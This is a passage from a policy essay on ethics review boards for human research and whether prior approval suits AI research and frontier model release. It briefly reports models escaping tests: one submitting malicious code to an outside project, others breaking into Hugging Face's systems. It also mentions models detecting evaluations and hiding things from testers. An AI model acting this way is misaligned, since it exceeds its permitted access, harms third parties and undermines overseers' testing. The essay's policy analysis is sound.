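In Alexander's summary of Whitney's history, the early boards had about a dozen members, mostly eminent doctors. They could be overprotective, but they understood research and were usually sensible. Then Gary Ellis, who ran OHRP's predecessor, suspended research at several leading universities, often over paperwork. Duke University's board, for example, had failed to record whether enough members attended its meetings. Frightened universities hired administrators to avoid suspensions. The staff of Northwestern University's board grew from two in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007.

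Alexander and Crawford both get an important date wrong. They say the crackdown began after a patient died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins in 1998. *IRB Decision-Making with Imperfect Knowledge* (2021) records that Ellen Roche died in 2001, and the study wasn't testing a treatment. Ellis had left his post in 2000, and Greg Koski, the first head of OHRP, suspended Johns Hopkins's federally funded research in July 2001.

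A report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives a better chronology. Between 1998 and 2002 the health department suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke in 1999 and Johns Hopkins in 2001. The report attributes the crackdown to a series of scandals, including the deaths of Nicole Wan, who received too much lidocaine in a University of Rochester study in 1996, and Gelsinger in 1999. The department's inspector general had also warned in June 1998 that the boards were too overworked to protect people properly. Duke's suspension lasted only four days, so Alexander exaggerates when he says the suspended institutions' studies were "all ruined". The fear of losing federal money probably did more damage than the suspensions.

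These corrections don't refute Whitney's main claim, because something clearly did change around 2000. ISIS-2 is a bigger problem for him, because Harvard's board demanded the trial's long consent form in the 1980s, during the supposedly good years when eminent doctors ran the boards and there were few administrators. Honeycutt and Weiss also cite a 1985 study by Stephen Ceci and colleagues, which found tentative evidence that boards were more likely to block research on politically sensitive topics. So the crackdown probably made the boards slower and more legalistic, but they were already too cautious.

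That supports Schneider, but it doesn't show that every version of prior approval must fail. Boards applying the same rules today behave very differently, so a reformer could reasonably hope to make the bad boards more like the good ones. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), boards may waive consent for a minimal-risk study if the waiver won't harm subjects' rights or welfare and the research isn't practicable without it. One medical researcher wrote in Alexander's follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten that boards had granted such a waiver every time the researcher's team asked. But Alexander's own board agreed to relax its consent requirements and then changed its mind.

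Alexander was less hopeful. He noted that lawyers sue institutions for harming people but not for failing to help them, and that journalists and regulators also pay more attention to harm. If he's right, restoring the rules of 1998 wouldn't make boards act as they did then.

Alexander still defended having something like a board. He argued that juries can't tell a careless researcher from one who did everything right and got unlucky, and that they sympathize with the injured patient. Researchers therefore need a standard they can point to in court, which is currently a board's approval. This is a serious objection to Schneider, who wanted lawsuits to replace much of what boards do. Schneider could answer that professional associations might write the standards, much as courts judge a doctor by what other competent doctors do. Researchers would then not need permission for each study, though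 they would be less certain whether they had complied.

### Why oversight gets stricter

Crawford describes a cycle in which a disaster leads the government to require approval in advance. This works for a while, but then there is another disaster, everyone decides the review was too lax, and the government makes it stricter. Like Schneider's board members, officials risk blame mainly for what they allow, so they have little reason to loosen the rules.

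He sees the same pattern in drug regulation, which became stricter after a poisonous medicine killed over 100 people in 1937 and again after thalidomide. He also sees it in nuclear power, where regulators demanded radiation levels "as low as reasonably achievable" instead of setting a safe limit. In environmental law, lawsuits rather than disasters drove the change, since each case an agency lost forced later agencies to write longer impact statements.

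The cycle could reconcile Whitney's history with Schneider's conclusion. Boards might work well for 25 years and still get steadily stricter, in which case restoring the old system would only restart the process. But the boards fit this pattern less well once Roche's death is dated correctly, because the government had suspended research at Duke two years before she died.

Crawford's history of drug regulation also includes a prior-approval system that seems to have worked. Under a 1938 law, companies had to submit new drugs to the FDA, but if it didn't answer within 60 days, the drug was automatically approved. Crawford thinks any overreach can't have been too bad, because American death rates fell faster over the next fifteen years or so than at any other time in the century. This doesn't show that the law caused the fall, but it suggests that a deadline can keep a licensing system from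 doing much harm. Congress removed the automatic approval in 1962, after the thalidomide scandal.

Crawford asks which kinds of safety regulation have avoided these traps, and suggests building codes, restaurant inspections and driver's licenses. He leaves the question open, but two of his examples suggest an answer. Drivers don't need a new license for each trip, and inspectors check a restaurant's kitchen without approving each meal. Building codes are a worse example because builders usually need permission for each project. Alexander complains that building housing in San Francisco takes 87 permits and two to three years. For research, the equivalent of a driver's license would be licensing a hospital to run low-risk studies and then inspecting its work.

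### Proposals since 2025

In October 2025 Morris and colleagues argued that an era of "Hyper-Protectionism" had begun around 2020. The revised Common Rule had just relaxed many requirements, so if this is right, federal rules can't be the main reason boards are strict. Their evidence for the date is thin, but they describe one way boards could become stricter without any new rule or disaster. David Levari and colleagues had asked people to act as board members and judge made-up research proposals. As the experimenters made unethical proposals rarer, participants began rejecting ambiguous ones they would have approved earlier. The participants weren't trained reviewers, but real board members may well do the same.

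Morris and colleagues would keep the boards and the Belmont Report but add ten principles, which they call the Mudd Code. Boards would have to finish each review quickly, with three weeks as a guide, and record their discussions for the public. Reviewers would sign their comments, and universities would publish yearly figures on delays and revisions. Each board would also include an advocate for science. According to Honeycutt and Weiss, the Academic Freedom Alliance has endorsed the code.

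The deadline and the published figures would probably help most, because they would make delays visible. The code would also require boards to justify every demand by one of the Belmont principles, but this would change little if Schneider is right that those principles are nearly empty. The code is unclear about minimal-risk studies, because it puts them outside the boards' mandate and then recommends a quick review for them.

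The Institute for Progress would instead let researchers choose their board. Universities usually make their researchers use the university's own board, while drug companies can pay an independent one. Independent boards reviewed 48 percent of research on experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. Competition would give boards a reason to approve good studies quickly, and Schneider thought the lack of one was among their main faults. But it would also give them a reason to please the people who pay them. The institute replies that university boards have conflicts of interest too, and that in Gelsinger's case the university had a financial stake in the company that hoped to profit from the trial. That's true, but it doesn't show that boards competing for customers would be any stricter.

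The US government is also considering changes. In June 2026 the health department (HHS) announced a plan to win early drug trials back from countries such as China and Australia. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) says that board approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can add up to 13 months before the first patient joins a trial. The FDA is considering a rule that would require trials with several sites to use a single board, even if they have no federal funding. The Common Rule already requires this for most federally funded studies. The Institute for Progress reports that in a flu vaccine trial testing this approach, hospitals that relied on a central board got approval in 81 days, compared with 121 for the others. Some hospitals still repeated parts of the review.

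A single board would remove much of the duplication that Schneider complained about, but researchers would still need permission for every study. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that most of the department's plan consists of nonbinding proposals, draft guidance and voluntary pilots. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a draft bill, circulated by Representative Jake Auchincloss, that would modernize the boards and presents Australia as a model. Copying Australia's system would make ethics boards more important, because researchers there can start many trials by notifying the drug regulator, but only after an ethics committee approves them.

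HHS is also planning to change the Common Rule. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported in September that the department had given notice of a rule that would redefine "undue influence" on vulnerable subjects. The administration says the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research", while Gill thinks the administration is putting researchers' convenience ahead of people's safety. Schneider, who thought special protections hurt vulnerable groups, might have welcomed looser ones. But the new definition would only change what boards look for, and researchers would still need their approval before starting a study.

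## Does the argument apply to review of AI research?

Commentators who apply this argument to AI usually start from ethics boards in general, and often from Whitney's history of them. Schneider's book is about research on people, so applying its argument to AI review extends it beyond his subject. How far it extends depends on the kind of review. A university panel can discuss a project's effects on society before funding it. A government or company can block a model's release. A committee could also protect AI systems from the people who experiment on them.

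### Stanford's panel

Most AI research never reaches an IRB, because an algorithm isn't a human subject and the Common Rule tells boards to disregard the long-range effects of findings. Stanford tried to fill this gap with ethics and society review, in which a panel discusses a project's risks to society before the university releases the project's grant.

Researchers attach a short statement to their proposal, naming the main risks and what they will do about them. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, give the example of a team building an AI system to keep students enrolled. The system might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep, so the team would bring in an expert on marginalized students and test whether the system works for different groups. If the funder likes a proposal on its merits, a panel of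 professors from fields as far apart as computer science and anthropology comments on it, and the researchers respond until the panel is ready to recommend releasing the money.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once about every large proposal and 29 percent of the small "seed" grants. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups and possible misuse of the results. Of the researchers surveyed, 58 percent said the panel had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through the review again. Researchers are usually less positive about IRBs. But a changed design doesn't prove that the review prevented harm, and defenders of IRBs lack that proof too.

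Little of Schneider's case applies to this panel. It controls one funder's money, so a researcher who dislikes its advice can look for another funder, and Schneider counted funders' ethics reviews among the existing safeguards. Expanding the panel would cause problems. Members of the Stanford team oppose handing these questions to IRBs, which they consider already overburdened. But Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals would take a great deal of professors' time and could turn their own coaching into a checklist. If every funder adopted such a panel, researchers would again need permission for each project.

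### A board for experiments on AIs

One tentative proposal is for a board to review experiments to protect the AI systems in them. Some of these systems may have interests that an experiment could harm, for instance by deceiving a model or manipulating its internal states. Decent treatment might also make future AIs with their own goals more willing to bargain with people rather than fight them. The board would adapt the Belmont principles. It might ask copies of a model for consent, let the model refuse perhaps 1 percent of experiments, and watch for signs of distress.

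Schneider's objection to event licensing fits this board closely. Researchers run huge numbers of these experiments, nobody knows which of them hurt anything, and many safety tests work only if the model doesn't know what is going on. A model with something to hide would also refuse the experiments most likely to expose it. The proposal allows for this by suggesting that companies could voluntarily run the board themselves. Standing rules would probably do more good for less effort. For example, a company could forbid its researchers from offering a model a deal they don't intend to honor.

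### Approving frontier models in 2026

In the United States, government approval of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, went from proposal to practice within a few months of 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order calls this voluntary and states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

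Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, its publicly available sibling. The ban was on use by foreigners, as the Brennan Center (2026) noted, but the public lost access altogether until July 1. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released the model widely only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same view in June.

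The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

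Companies also review their own models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. In September, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, so the people who want to release the model also decide whether it is safe enough.

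### The case against approval

In his essay for Roots of Progress, Crawford offers liability as one alternative to approval. In the early twentieth century, new laws made it easier for injured factory workers to get compensation, which gave employers a reason to make factories safer. Crawford says injury rates eventually fell by around 90 percent. He doesn't think liability can solve everything, but he uses the example to show that approval isn't the only way to make something safe.

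Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of technology regulation, argued against AI licensing in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023). They argued that no agency could be expert in AI in general, because the risks of AI in policing have little to do with the risks of AI in music, and that an agency covering every use would in effect regulate the whole economy. They also argued that the leading companies would help write the rules and could use them to burden smaller rivals, and that many assessments would be out of date before anyone finished them, because developers update their systems weekly or even daily. They would rely instead on existing agencies, many of which can already recall unsafe products. A more recent article from the think tank AEI similarly favors standards that practitioners develop from experience.

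Given the history of IRBs, another worry is that even a modest, sensible board may become stricter after each scandal. If AI speeds up medical research, a cautious board that slows AI research could have more unseen victims than any IRB.

The American arrangement is worse than IRBs on one of Schneider's main complaints about them. IRBs work under a published rule, but AI companies face a framework that the public can't read. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which his family had invested.

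But these are objections to secrecy and favoritism, and many of the people who make them accept some form of approval. Transformer's article notes that Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thought a formal system limited to the biggest models could be good and even necessary, but expected the government to build a bad one. Congress could require published standards and let companies appeal to a court. It could also set a deadline after which approval is automatic, as the 1938 drug law did.

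OpenAI's internal release review has the opposite weakness to an IRB's. A company that refuses to release its own model loses sales and may fall behind its rivals, so if its reviewers are biased, they are probably biased towards approval.

### Outsiders and lawsuits

Schneider could compare researchers with journalists partly because an interviewee can decline. Most people whom a dangerous AI system might hurt never get that choice. In July 2026 a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing submitted malicious code to a real software project, whose maintainer had not agreed to take part. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models also broke out of an internal test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Waeiss and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on groups, where someone who refuses to join a study can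 still suffer from its results if other members agree. Consent can't protect people in this position, so the case for reviewing such research beforehand is stronger than the case for reviewing an interview.

But both accidents happened during testing, so a review just before release would have come too late. Like Dan Markingson's drug trial, the work needed supervision while it was under way. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Such measures would probably have done more against accidents like these than a committee's review of the research plan.

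Lawsuits can still deter many of the harms that AI causes. Conditions favored them in Crawford's factory example, where injuries were frequent, everyone knew where they had happened, and the employer could afford to pay. Much the same is true when a company's model gives a customer ruinous advice. But if a model helped to start an epidemic that killed a million people, damages at $10 million a life would come to $10 trillion, which no AI developer could pay. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no more to lose from a disaster ten times worse. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy, but no insurer would write one for $10 trillion.

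Schneider's after-the-fact sanctions are therefore weakest against the AI risks that people worry about most. But regulators don't have to choose between sanctions and prior approval for all of AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that many industries are subject to both approval and liability.

### What reviewers would need to know

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. An IRB can judge only a written plan, but a reviewer can test a finished AI model. The results may mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested, but they are still better evidence than a written plan.

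Drug regulators have other advantages over AI reviewers. A drug is a particular molecule, and regulators know from experience which harms to look for, such as liver damage. Trials enroll enough patients to estimate how often those harms occur. With frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell see "deep ambiguity about harms", meaning that nobody can list everything that might go wrong or reliably estimate how likely it is. The product is also hard to define, because several companies may help build and adapt one system.

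Thierer and Chilson's point about expertise is strongest against an agency that oversees all AI. Checking only whether a model could carry out serious cyberattacks would be a much narrower job, and some people can already do it. Mowshowitz reports that the government's AI testing center has agreements with five leading developers and that its tests haven't noticeably slowed releases. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes bringing in specialists from four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. A hospital's IRB could not assemble that much expertise for every study it receives.

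AI review is also easier to defend because it would cover fewer projects. IRBs handle many studies, most of them harmless, whereas the Center for American Progress counts three American AI developers with a clear lead and a handful of others behind them. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can see what each is doing. This advantage would disappear if every update needed a new license. Regulators would have to decide which changes make a model new, and if they took the cautious view that all changes do, they would bring back event licensing.

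Carpenter and Ezell also see a benefit in drug companies behaving well in front of their regulator because they will need approval for their next product. Schneider considered it an abuse that researchers avoid challenging an IRB for the same reason. A large AI company can afford lawyers, which a graduate student usually can't, but it may still give in, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

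### Papers, code and weights

The charge of censorship applies to some AI research much better than to the release of models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They expect courts to let the government require approval before a model is released if Congress passes a law authorizing it. Just Security likewise argued in June that courts would quickly stop a permit system that no statute authorized.

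Mark and Scher also consider letting the government classify AI research, as it does with some nuclear research. Courts would presume this unconstitutional unless the government could show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. Both favor restricting dangerous AI, so their legal doubts are more persuasive than the same doubts from an opponent of regulation.

The law on software is unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export his encryption program. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech, but the case left no binding precedent. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. That seems wise, because a court could otherwise strike the whole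 system down. Vagle's approach also roughly follows Hamburger's distinction between licensing products and licensing words, under which a company might need permission to sell a model but not to publish a paper about how it works.

### Delay and the break-even point

Delay is the main charge against IRBs, but some people who fear AI want regulation because it causes delay. They accept that agencies like the FDA obstruct useful work and hope a similar agency would obstruct AI long enough to make it safe. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. It now supports "pacing the frontier" so that safety keeps up with capabilities, and its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

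A review board is a clumsy way to delay AI research. It would also slow down safety research, it would have no power over developers abroad, and it would be least burdensome for the companies with the most lawyers. A government that wanted slower progress could limit the size of training runs directly. Review makes more sense if the reviewers are likely to find dangers that the developer missed.

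Suppose that reviewing a model delays its release, and that 500 people die as a result. (By the generous arithmetic used earlier for IRBs, a month's delay would cause about this many deaths if the model supplied a quarter of one year's American medical progress.) Suppose also that the reviewers are trying to prevent an accident that would kill a million people. Review would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it cut the probability of the accident by 0.05 percentage points (500 divided by 1,000,000).

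That sounds tiny, but whether review can achieve it depends on how likely the accident was to begin with:

| Chance of the accident without review | Share of the risk that review must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 percent |
| 1 in 2,000 | All of it |
| 1 in 10,000 | Cannot break even |

In the last case, even perfect reviewers would save only 100 lives on average, while the delay would cause 500 deaths. Two people who agree about everything except the first column can therefore disagree about whether the same board is worth having, and neither has the data to show who is right. The dispute over IRBs was never this open, because a clinical trial can kill no more patients than it enrolls. If a trial had a few hundred subjects, saving all of them would not justify a delay that caused 500 deaths.

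The size of the possible disaster is the best reason to treat frontier AI differently, but it could also be used to justify almost any demand, because a reviewer can always imagine a million deaths and withhold approval. As a check, reviewers could publish what each review found, what the developer changed as a result and how long the review took. IRBs have mostly failed to do this. If reviewers went through several dozen models without finding a serious danger that the developer had missed, delaying the next one by a month would be hard to defend.
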